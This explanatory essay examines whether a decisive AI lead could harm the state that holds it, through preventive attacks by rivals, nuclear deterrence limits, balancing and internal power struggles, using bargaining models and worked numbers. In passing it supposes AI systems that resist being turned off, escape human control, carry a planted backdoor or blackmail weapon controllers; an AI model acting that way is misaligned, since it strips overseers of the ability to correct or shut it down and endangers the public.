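# Does a Decisive AI Lead Destabilise the State That Holds It?

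## What is a decisive AI lead, and how could it harm the state that has it?

A decisive AI lead is an advantage in artificial intelligence so large that the state with it could get its way against every rival and keep that position. No state has one today. The idea matters to governments because several American companies say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, and then superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people in nearly all of them. A country that built such systems well before the others might apply them to weapons, industry and intelligence work until nobody could resist it. Such a lead could also harm the state that wins it, though most writing on the subject treats it as a prize to win or a threat to avert. A state on its way to a decisive lead might provoke an attack, drive other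 countries into a hostile alliance, convince itself to fight wars it cannot win, or break down in an internal struggle over who controls the new power.

The holder is the state that has the decisive lead, or that others believe has it or is about to get it. A laggard is a rival state that is behind and fears the consequences of the holder's lead.

### Where the idea came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first explicitly defined a "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked whether a single AI project might one day dictate the future. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, gives his definition as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom's reasoning depended on the gap between the leading project and the next. In the historical cases he examined,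 the leader was ahead by a few months to a few years. A lead of that length gives little advantage if progress is slow. If AI improves very fast as it nears superintelligence, however, a project that reaches this stage only slightly later may still be far inferior when the leader becomes superintelligent.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, objected in the same reading group that new technologies usually spread. A small group with better tools still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and it usually gains more by selling its technology than by hoarding it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. The objection is much weaker when the leader is a great power, because a state with a quarter of the world's output need only triple it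 to match all the others combined.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, moved states to the centre of the argument. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, collected statements of this view and broke it into steps. First, AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on human experts and any gap between leader and follower widens. The leader then uses its systems to design and mass-produce new weapons and defences, from drone swarms to missile interceptors. After that, it can disarm its opponents, or threaten to, with little loss to itself. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, accepted that AI might give one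 state a "strategic monopoly". They warned that some rival leaders may turn to preventive action, which would endanger the state closest to a decisive lead.

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American policy research organisation, sorted the dangers of AGI into five national security problems. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, put them before a Senate subcommittee the following month:

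1. Wonder weapons. AGI might suddenly give its first owner a decisive capability. Mitre's example is a "splendid first cyber strike", which exploits so many flaws in an enemy's defences that the enemy cannot strike back by the same means.
2. Systemic shifts. AGI might change the terms of military competition, such as the balance between hiding and finding or between precision and mass. Here the state that adopts the technology best gains more than the state that invents it.
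3. Empowered non-experts. A "malicious mentor" could take amateurs through the steps of making a dangerous weapon.
4. Artificial entities. An AI system might act with enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right, and in the extreme resist attempts to turn it off.
5. Instability. The race for AGI might bring on the very conflict that the racers hope to deter.

### From a capability lead to a decisive advantage

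Being "ahead in AI" can mean several things. A capability lead means having AI systems that do more than any rival's, or do it better. It is not yet military or political power. A fielded military advantage means that the armed forces use that capability, through equipment, plans and trained people, on a scale that changes who would win a fight. A decisive strategic advantage is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes against all rivals and to keep that position indefinitely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it in nearly the same words. Such an advantage requires more than firepower. The United States and Russia can each destroy the other, but neither dominates. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than the ability to threaten destruction, since the dominant power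 may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones.

Suppose that one state's models can find serious software flaws eight months before anyone else's. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in narrow areas, and uses cyber security as its example. At first the state has only a list of flaws. To turn this list into a weapon, its services must write code that exploits each flaw reliably, get that code into the networks that matter, work out what will happen when those networks fail, and fit the result into the army's and navy's plans. They can hardly rehearse on the enemy's systems without alerting it. Many of the same flaws will also be in the state's own banks and power stations. The state can fix them, which reveals the flaws to anyone who studies the fixes, or remain open to attack.

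If all this takes ten months, the state gains nothing from its eight-month lead, because by then its rivals will have used their own models to find the flaws and their engineers will have fixed them. If it takes three months, the state can use its advantage for five months before its rivals catch up.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon expects this kind of delay almost always, because an idea has to go through engineering, production and exercises before it can be used. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they assimilate it. He compared an unready force to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Grace also points out that AI might outdo the rest of humanity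 in total without giving anyone a strategic advantage, if different parties control the copies.

A fielded advantage is still possible. Fearon grants that a state could greatly strengthen its conventional operations, at least in the short run, if it alone could root out every enemy cyber intrusion and disable the enemy's command and surveillance networks. Between nuclear powers, even that would fall short of a decisive advantage because of the secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after the enemy has struck first. Nuclear weapons can destroy a country's cities without first defeating its army, so an attacker that eliminates 95 of 100 warheads could still lose five cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) therefore holds that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.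 The splendid cyber strike Mitre describes would not do this, because it would stop a cyber reply but leave the enemy's missile submarines at sea.

Fearon doubts that any AI could meet the condition against a well-prepared opponent. Such an opponent can cut its nuclear command off from outside networks or find ways to deliver warheads without missiles, and the attacker gets one attempt at an operation it has never been able to test. Aschenbrenner would reply that the example assumes a fixed lead, whereas a lead in automated research grows. Whether it would grow is disputed, and so is how far ahead anyone is now. Pruet and colleagues see only a few countries producing the most advanced models, but many groups not far behind.

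### What rivals believe

A laggard cannot inspect the holder's laboratories, so it has to act on an estimate. Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, concludes that the true rate of progress matters less for deterrence than what decision-makers believe about it. Those beliefs may be badly wrong. The retired general Jack Shanahan told Pruet and colleagues that leaders hear from some people that AI will end the human race and from others that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Patell and Guest cite AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power. Rivals may thus treat a state as the holder because of products that its government neither owns nor controls.

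In Patell and Guest's analysis, an adversary of the United States may be unsure whether AI can yield a decisive advantage, whether the Americans are on track to get it, and whether they would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. For illustration, the adversary's leaders might see a 30 per cent chance that the advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the Americans will reach it if it is, and a 40 per cent chance that they will abuse it once they have it. Together, these give a 6 per cent chance of national ruin in the leaders' eyes. If a company then announces a breakthrough and the second figure rises to 90 per cent, the danger they see rises to almost 11 per cent, even though no weapon has changed. Underrating a real lead is also risky, since a rival may defy a threat it should have taken seriously.

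The timing of the danger also depends on expectations. A state starts a preventive war because it expects to be weaker later, whereas it launches a preemptive attack because it believes it is about to be attacked. A lagging state considering preventive war has most reason to act before its rival's lead is complete. The leading state could therefore be attacked over an advantage that it does not yet have and may never get.

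A state can cause this kind of fear without intending any harm. International relations scholars use the term "security dilemma" for a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so that they respond. The builders of a missile shield may intend it purely for defence, but it looks like preparation for a strike without fear of retaliation to a neighbour that relies on its missiles for safety.

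A commitment problem, in which a state cannot credibly promise not to use its future power, is harder to resolve by talking. The laggard may believe everything the present government says and still worry about what the leading state will do in ten years. By then the leading state may be so strong that it can break its promise without consequences, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem. It may also have different leaders, or the same leaders with greater ambitions, which they call "type shift". Reassurance, which means convincing others that one will not use one's power to destroy or subjugate them, has to address both worries.

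### What counts as harm from the lead

A decisive AI lead could harm the state that has it by causing an international crisis or internal instability. An international crisis is a confrontation between states with a raised risk of force. Internal instability is a serious threat to the state's constitutional order, civil peace, or control over its own armed forces and AI. It includes a general staff that stops answering to the government or an AI system that its operators cannot shut down, but not bitter elections or rising unemployment by themselves.

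But a leading state can have troubles that its lead did not cause. The test is whether the state is worse off than it would have been without the lead, since AI might have caused the same trouble anyway. Mueller similarly asks whether the race for AGI would bring hostilities "that would not otherwise occur". He argues that it would do so only if national leaders first acquired a new motive to use force, such as insecurity or hubris, and deterrence then failed to restrain them.

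Many of the dangers on Mitre and Predd's list do not clearly come from the lead itself. Amateurs who use AI to make pathogens endanger every country, whether or not it is ahead. Fearon considers this threat and AI-assisted mass subversion more pressing than wonder weapons, and attributes both to the spread of AI rather than its concentration in one country. A system that escapes control is dangerous whoever builds it, so it counts against the lead only if being ahead makes the builder more likely to lose control. Instability can come from a lead, but two evenly matched countries can also frighten each other badly. The lead is plainly the cause of harm in the case of a wonder weapon, because rivals have a reason to act first when only one state is about to get it.

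"Without the lead" can mean a world in which nobody is far ahead or one in which the rival is, and arguments about AI races often confuse the two. An American president who hears that a lead invites attack will answer that a Chinese lead would be worse. That may be true, but the American lead may still leave the country less safe than rough parity would. Comparing the lead with parity shows how the lead itself affects its holder, whereas governments keep racing because they compare it with a rival's lead.

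### The routes to harm

The most direct way a lead could harm the state that has it is through an attack by a rival that is behind. Mueller's list of possible targets includes data centres, chip factories, power supplies and researchers, and his list of means includes missiles, sabotage and assassination.

A state with a decisive lead may also harm itself through failed coercion. Coercion means using threats, rather than conquest, to make another state act or refrain from acting. If a government sure of its superiority makes a demand and the other side refuses, the government must back down in public or fight. Fearon doubts that even a superb arms industry would give its owner much power to coerce a nuclear state as weak as North Korea. Other countries may also turn to balancing, which means arming or forming alliances to check a stronger state. This could leave the leading state with more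 and better-armed enemies than before. A state can also become overconfident without any hostile move by others. Pruet and colleagues warn that a clearer picture of the competition can itself encourage adventurism by persuading a state that it can win.

A decisive AI lead could also create dangers inside the state that holds it. A country that has held together against a feared rival may quarrel more once that rival is no longer a threat. Someone could also use the AI to seize power. Amadori and colleagues find it unclear whether the winner of an AI race could stay stable, especially if it is a democracy, because whoever controls a superintelligence could subvert any existing political or military authority. That person could be someone other than the head of government, such as an engineer who planted a backdoor in the system.

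Even without a coup, there could be open conflict over who controls AI. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) describes one future in which American companies develop AI with little interference and another in which Washington takes over its development. The shift from the first to the second might be rough, with companies, agencies and the armed forces each claiming the same machines. Accidents are another risk. Miles Brundage, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security. The leading state runs the most capable systems first, so it may also be the first to experience their failures.

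Most of this literature treats the United States as the holder, but the holder could be a democracy or a one-party state. Pavel and colleagues included a "Chinese surprise" among their scenarios, although the experts they consulted in 2023 thought a major Chinese breakthrough highly unlikely. In spoken testimony two years later, Mitre said Washington should have plans ready in case China gets ahead. The two kinds of state would probably differ most in the domestic effects of a lead. A democracy has elections, courts and independent companies, which can restrain a would-be usurper but can also contest the government's control of the AI. Mueller describes China's AI enterprise as under more central control, so an open struggle between companies and the state seems less likely there. *Superintelligence Strategy* also raises the possibility that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime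 unshakable. But a faction that captured the systems from within the ruling party would face fewer independent institutions able to stop it.

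## Would an AI lead be decisive, and would it last?

An AI lead would fully protect its holder only if rivals could neither retaliate nor catch up. Aschenbrenner thinks this could happen, because automated research would let a state with a lead of months build weapons that overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also fear that a lead could be this decisive.

### How a lead of months could grow

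The lead grows, measured in research progress, even though the follower's research will eventually speed up too. Suppose that AI makes a country's research ten times faster once it reaches a certain level, and that a rival's AI reaches that level six months later. In those six months the leader makes as much progress as it would previously have made in five years. The rival then speeds up as well but stays six months behind, which at the new pace amounts to five years of research at the old pace. If AI only doubled the speed of research, the same delay would amount to one year.

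*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They were predicting something none of them had seen happen. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a reason for doubt: each further gain may require more computing power and data than the last. AI might overcome this by repeatedly finding more efficient ways to train its successors, but nobody knows whether those discoveries would also become harder to make.

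### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence only by letting its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy could use them, or by providing a nearly perfect defence against them. He thinks neither is likely against a state that has prepared its forces well.

To destroy the weapons first, an attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of warheads, and hit them all at nearly the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work on the first attempt. A plan with 1,000 essential steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable and independent of the rest, would succeed only about 37 per cent of the time. An attacker could improve on this by sending several missiles at each target, but it still would not know its odds, which is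 Fearon's main objection. Air traffic managers learn how reliable their system is by running it every day, but nobody can run a first strike in advance. An AI could simulate one a million times, but every run would depend on the same untested assumptions about the enemy.

Finding the targets is also difficult. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which discusses sensor fusion, the combining of readings from many sensors into one picture of where things are. Geist argues that no computer could do this well enough for a disarming strike, because the readings are incomplete and interpreting them would take too much computation. The defender can make this harder by adding decoys. If each of 100 launchers travels with nine convincing dummies, the attacker has to sort or hit 1,000 targets.

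Proofs that a problem is intractable often rule out a perfect solution but not a good one. A good solution would be enough in most kinds of war, but a disarming nuclear strike has to be almost perfect. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) advise the American armed forces to look for uses of AI that exploit deception. Geist co-wrote the report, so it is not independent support for his view, but it does suggest that AI can help forces hide as well as find those that are hiding.

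Randomness also limits what an attacker can predict. In Fearon's example, a general tosses a coin in private to choose a line of attack. However clever an AI is, it cannot predict the choice before the order goes out, because it cannot see the coin. A submarine captain could choose a patrol route in the same way, but a random route would not protect a submarine that the enemy could see. If AI made it possible to find submarines at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, beyond the reach of the forces that hunt them. Fearon credits this idea to Andrew Lim.

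An attacker might prefer to disable the weapons with a cyber attack. The usual defence is an air gap, a physical separation between a system and all outside networks. Nuclear systems already have air gaps to a significant degree, and Fearon thinks stronger AI would make stricter ones worthwhile. A state cannot cut every link, because submarines and some mobile launchers need to receive orders by radio or sound. He expects that strong encryption and printed tables of random codes could protect these signals, but this is a guess. Even a successful cyber attack on the command system would disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would have to bomb them or overthrow the enemy government before it recovered.

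Fearon thinks perfect missile defence would be even harder, and an enemy could get around it. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably. Agents could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the country, perhaps along drug-trafficking routes, or an unmanned submarine could carry one into a port. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked airfields with them.

The most convincing of these countermeasures need no advanced AI. A lagging state could build decoys, disperse its launchers and keep more submarines at sea while its rival was still turning research into weapons. But Fearon accepts that how fast a state responded would depend on its politics and organisation, and a state that ignored the danger until its rival's research was moving ten times faster might respond too late. He also has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control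 the weapons, except that there might then be more serious worries than nuclear deterrence.

### What a stronger state could still win

Nuclear weapons also limit what a state can do with the wealth and conventional strength that AI might bring. Fearon compares conflict between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, decided by size, strength and skill. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, which it can do even when it is losing on the battlefield, and the side willing to accept more risk wins.

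North Korea is his example. It has less than half of South Korea's population, 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. In a contest of strength alone, it would be nearly helpless against a determined major power unless another came to its aid. Yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear programme. Suppose Washington would accept a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war to overthrow Kim Jong Un, while Kim would accept a 50 per cent risk to stay in power. Neither figure would change if the American economy were ten times larger or the United States had an army of robots.

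AI could still change how much risk a state accepts in a crisis, even if it doesn't let that state disarm its rival. If better defences cut the expected American loss from ten cities to one, a president might accept more risk. Some scholars think nuclear superiority had this effect in past crises. Fearon grants that AI might reduce the damage a state expects from retaliation, but he thinks the other side would respond by protecting its forces better. A leading state could therefore have more bargaining power for a while and still be vulnerable to retaliation.

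Nuclear deterrence also leaves many places unprotected. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a nuclear power will not risk its cities over every island or border district. Fearon accepts that the first states to use AI well in battle may take territory of this kind, as Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh with the help of drones. The effect depends on which state is ahead. If China led, better targeting might help it disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and Washington would have to decide how much nuclear risk to accept in defending the island. Fearon expects such AI to favour the defender once both sides have it, because an attacker has to cross open ground.

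### Threats that nobody can foresee

People who make these arguments are setting limits on machines that would by definition be cleverer than they are. Rendall and colleagues compare humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define something we cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat that is hard to conceive of need not be improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They are writing about AI that escapes human control, but the point applies equally to new weapons.

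The reply weakens any claim, including Geist's, to be certain that AI cannot disarm a nuclear power. But it does not make a disarming strike likely, and some of the limits on AI do not depend on what people can imagine. For example, however intelligent an AI is, it cannot work out the result of a coin toss without information about the coin.

Fearon himself objects to unlimited speculation on practical grounds, comparing it to Calvinball, the comic-strip game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AI might do anything that physics allows, he argues, no defence is worth building, and the only rational policy is to destroy all such research everywhere. Racing to develop it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. The possibility of an unforeseeable weapon is therefore a poor reason for a state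 to seek the lead, though a state that is behind may still fear such a weapon.

### How large is the current lead?

Chinese companies are the main rivals of the leading American ones, and published estimates put them two to nine months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the gap at six and a half months, because the best Chinese models now score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did that long ago. It also quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, who put the American lead at six to nine months. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, some assessments place Chinese open models, which anyone can download, three to six months behind the most advanced closed American ones. The research group Epoch AI puts the gap closer to seven months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*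 gives the lowest estimate, two or three months, down from 12 to 14.

Public tests can miss unreleased models. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates models that are not publicly available, so the true gap may be larger or smaller than it looks. American companies may hold back systems too. Past scores also cannot show what would happen if one country's research suddenly sped up.

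The gap in computing power is much wider. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the US share of the world's AI chip cluster performance at about 75 per cent and China's at 15 per cent as of May 2025, a ratio of five to one. The figures differ too much to combine, but both matter to the argument about automated research, because a country with five or sixteen times the computing power could run that many times as many artificial researchers, even if the two countries' models were equally good.

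Whether the lead will last depends partly on how China has kept up. Asia Society doubts that America can preserve a lead by denying China chips, because the gap narrowed while it tightened export controls. 80,000 Hours argues that China could not have kept up without American help. If that is right, stricter controls could still lengthen the lead.

### How close must a rival stay?

A rival may not need to match the leader to deny it a decisive advantage, because the advantage depends on the size of the gap. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, notes that reaching superintelligence a week before China would not automatically make America supreme. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with numbered levels of capability. A state at level 30, for example, may have a decisive advantage only if its rival is still at level 15, whereas advocates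 of racing seem to imagine it would have one over everyone below it, including a rival at level 29. A state at level 29 can use its own AI to find flaws in its networks, design decoys and spot preparations for an attack, even if it does so slightly worse than the leader would.

Spies could keep a laggard that close by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale of five security levels, of which only the highest can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 AI companies were at about level two or three, and they were very unlikely to reach level four or five with a few months of quick fixes. A laggard can also distil a better model, which means paying for ordinary access to it and training its own system to imitate the answers. Catching up is also cheaper than leading if each advance costs more than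 the last.

Theft has limits, however, because a stolen model includes the leader's progress only up to the day it was taken, and the thief still needs chips to run it and people who can improve it. If the leader's research has become ten times faster, a copy stolen six months ago is five years out of date at the old pace. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an essay on American strategy, similarly observes that software may be easy to copy, but hardware, infrastructure and skilled people are far harder to reproduce. China's advances might spread to rivals faster than America's, at least at first, because most Chinese AI companies publish their best models. Beijing could order them to stop, and would have good reason to if it thought a model decisive.

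If AI progress sped up enough, the leader could stay ahead despite spying and imitation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such a speed-up would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have a decisive advantage. That is a good reason not to race, but it offers little reassurance to the laggard, which might face an overwhelming power whether or not the leader kept control.

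### Turning an advantage into a result

Even a lasting AI lead has to produce something a government wants. Andrew Lohn examines this problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A state must develop and deploy AI, gain a specific competitive advantage from it, and have a "theory of victory", an account of how that advantage will achieve its goal despite the enemy's efforts. Any of these steps can fail. Depending on the use, an AI advantage may be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. For example, software that reads satellite images faster might decide a battle against tanks in a desert but be useless against submarines, and it could do harm if it led commanders to trust the enemy's decoys.

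Lohn expects AI to provide only a limited number of decisive advantages, because of bottlenecks outside AI and the adversary's countermeasures. The lead may also be too small and brief to be decisive. His six theories of victory include cooperation, in which states share the supply chain and the rewards; denial, which means preventing adversaries from achieving their goals; and dominance, in which a stronger competitor imposes its will on a weaker one that has little recourse. Dominance has been America's main approach to AI, according to CSET, and a decisive strategic advantage would require it. Fearon's argument is strongest against dominance, because a nuclear-armed rival does have recourse. Denial requires much less, since the United States could stop China from conquering Taiwan without being able to disarm China.

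Time is the other constraint. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) expects AI discoveries to spread rapidly to America's rivals, leaving Washington little time to build something durable from them. The Cipher Brief considers the present lead effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Suppose a country is seven months ahead of its rival, and both need three years to turn a new model into a working weapon. The leader still gets the weapon seven months earlier, but for the last 29 months before it is ready, the rival can use an equally good model to prepare a defence.

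AI might shorten those three years by running factories as well as laboratories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reasons to doubt that this would happen quickly: military strength depends largely on having many weapons, and robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. Fearon adds that a new weapon requires thousands of decisions by people and organisations that want different things. The state that best reforms its arms industry may therefore gain the most militarily, and such reform is mostly a political achievement.

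### Danger without protection

Rivals respond to the AI lead they fear, which may exceed the leading state's actual ability to protect itself. That state may therefore face rivals that expect it to become unstoppable but can still destroy its cities.

Something like this has happened with missile defence. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited such defences, but has never had a shield that could stop a full Russian attack. Fearon reports that Russian worries about the American programme still appear to have contributed to Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that threatens American coasts and that missile defences cannot intercept.

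A laggard that feared an AI-assisted first strike might go further. It might hide bombs in the leading state's ports, or program missiles to need no contact after launch, which Fearon calls dangerous. Such measures could stay in place long after the laggard had caught up. In a crisis, as Rendall and colleagues warn, even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack, and a laggard might strike before the lead seemed complete. The leading state might win some concessions from rivals that overestimated it, but on a vital matter a nuclear power could refuse and raise the risk of war.

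Doubt about whether an AI lead would be decisive ought to make racing less attractive, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with a game. Two states get 3 points each if neither races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Because the winner's advantage may not be decisive, they lower the 4 to 3, so a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But if the rival races, racing still gives 1 instead of 0, so a state never does worse by racing. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further claim that a state which holds back makes its rival more likely to do the same. It also depends on governments accepting the lower figure. A government that still expects a decisive advantage will value winning at 4 and race, even if winning would actually leave its rivals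 frightened and still able to retaliate.

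## Would a laggard attack before the lead became decisive?

A laggard that expects its rival to become unstoppable has a reason to attack while it still can. But war harms both sides, so both could be better off with a deal that divided the same gains without fighting. James Fearon examined this puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thirty years before he wrote about AGI. He found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may disagree about who would win, because each has secrets about its forces and a motive to bluff. Or the state that is growing stronger may be unable to promise credibly that it will keep the deal, which is known as a commitment problem.

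Preventive war results from the second problem. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showed why the size and speed of the shift in power matter. Before the shift, the holder can offer the laggard no more than it has at that point. If the laggard stands to lose more than that from the shift, no offer will satisfy it.

### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields 1 unit every period for ever. A unit next period is worth 0.9 of a unit today, so the whole stream is worth 10 units today. The winner of a war takes all of it. The laggard would win today with probability 0.5, and fighting would cost it 1 unit.

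An attack today is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to the laggard. If it waits, the holder can give it at most all of today's prize, worth 1. By next period the laggard's chance of winning will have fallen to q, and the holder will offer it only what it could get by fighting then, which is 10q − 1. Discounted to today, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.9(10q − 1), or 0.1 + 9q. If q is below about 0.43, this is less than 4, and the laggard attacks even if the holder offers it all of today's prize.

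If war reduces the laggard's payoff by 4.5 units, an attack is worth only 0.5. By waiting, the laggard gets today's prize, which is worth 1 unit, even if it gets nothing afterwards. It therefore waits, no matter how far its odds of winning will fall.

| Laggard's odds next period | War costs 1: attack now | War costs 1: wait | War costs 4.5: attack now | War costs 4.5: wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
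| 50% | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 1.45 |
| 45% | 4.0 | 4.15 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

When war would do little damage, a fall of seven percentage points is enough to start one, because today's prize is only a tenth of the total, too little to offset much future loss. If the damage would exceed 4, there is no incentive to start a war.

A slow decline in the laggard's chance of winning a war is also less dangerous than a sudden one. With a war cost of 1, a laggard whose chance was about to drop from 50 to 20 per cent in a single period would attack. If it dropped by six percentage points a period for five periods, the holder could prevent an attack each time with concessions. An AI lead that took ten years to build would thus be safer for its holder than the same lead gained in one year, and a sudden speed-up in automated research would be the most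 dangerous case.

The example assumes that both sides know the odds, that each cares only about its average gain, that one war settles the dispute permanently, and that the holder will use its later advantage as fully as it can. It also assumes that the loser gets nothing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) instead models two countries that choose how fast to develop AGI, where the one that finishes second still gains something from using the technology. If each state in the worked example were guaranteed 0.3 per period whoever won, only 0.7 would be in dispute, and a war cost above 2.8 would prevent an attack.

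### What nuclear retaliation changes

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to think that a war between the United States and China would be too damaging to start. A laggard that bombed the holder's data centres might lose its own cities in return. If the laggard could still retaliate after the holder had pulled ahead, the holder could not exploit its lead as fully as the example assumes, so the laggard would have more reason to wait.

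This reasoning weakens if the laggard fears something worse than losing the prize. Suppose it values national ruin at minus 10 and is certain that the holder will ruin it next period. Waiting is then worth 1 − 9 = −8. Attacking now gives it an even chance of winning the whole prize or being ruined. Those outcomes average zero, so an attack is worth zero minus the cost of the war. The laggard therefore attacks if the war costs less than 8, and a cost of 4.5 no longer deters it.

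But few leaders would be certain of ruin. Suppose the war cost is 4.5 and they expect to keep half the prize if the holder turns out to be harmless. An attack would then look better than waiting only if they thought ruin more than about 74 per cent likely, so leaders who put it at 10 per cent would wait.

A frightened laggard is also unlikely to begin with all-out war. It could try sabotage, which would bring it far smaller losses as long as the leading state did not escalate in response.

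### When nobody can see the shift coming

A laggard would not know how far its odds were going to fall. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that most large and rapid shifts in power come from a state's decision to arm. If its rivals could see that decision clearly, they would threaten to attack and the state would hold back, so there would be neither a shift nor a war. If they cannot see it, the state is tempted to arm in secret and present them with the finished weapon. Rivals that expect this may attack on weak evidence. Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which Washington justified by weapons programmes that Iraq no longer had.

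In the worked example, even weak evidence that a rival will pull ahead can lead the laggard to attack. Suppose the laggard's odds will either fall to 20 per cent next period or stay at 50 per cent, and war again costs 1. The laggard attacks if it thinks the fall is more than about 22 per cent likely. Near that threshold, almost four out of five attacks would hit a rival that was not about to pull ahead.

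AI is harder to observe than most weapons. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. One side may also have secretly broken into the other's networks. Two states could then go to war with each expecting to win, which would add Fearon's first problem, private information, to his second, the inability to commit to a deal.

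AI also differs from the arms programmes that Debs and Monteiro had in mind. A government that decides to build a bomb can decide to stop, but an AI lead comes partly from companies competing for customers, and a threat against the government may not slow them down.

In her chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps sees the danger in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable because states would share an understanding of the risks. The bargaining model only partly supports this. Openness would prevent attacks on states that were not about to pull ahead, but clear proof that a rival was about to do so could provoke one. Greater speed would also leave less time to strike a deal. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* says that uncertainty might either strengthen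 the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and closeness they cannot judge.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

No state has yet gone to war to stop another's AI programme. The nearest precedent is the record of attacks on nuclear programmes, where a weaker state was also about to gain a weapon that would change the balance of power. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) covers cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked such a programme or seriously considered it, and compares these pairs of countries statistically with others. An attack, or serious consideration of one, was more likely if the two countries had fought each other before, if the country with the programme was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies were far apart.

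The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their foreign policies now differ widely. The finding about autocracy applies only if China is ahead. On this evidence, a Chinese lead would be somewhat more likely to provoke an American attack than an American lead would be to provoke a Chinese one, though a pattern among nuclear programmes may not apply to data centres.

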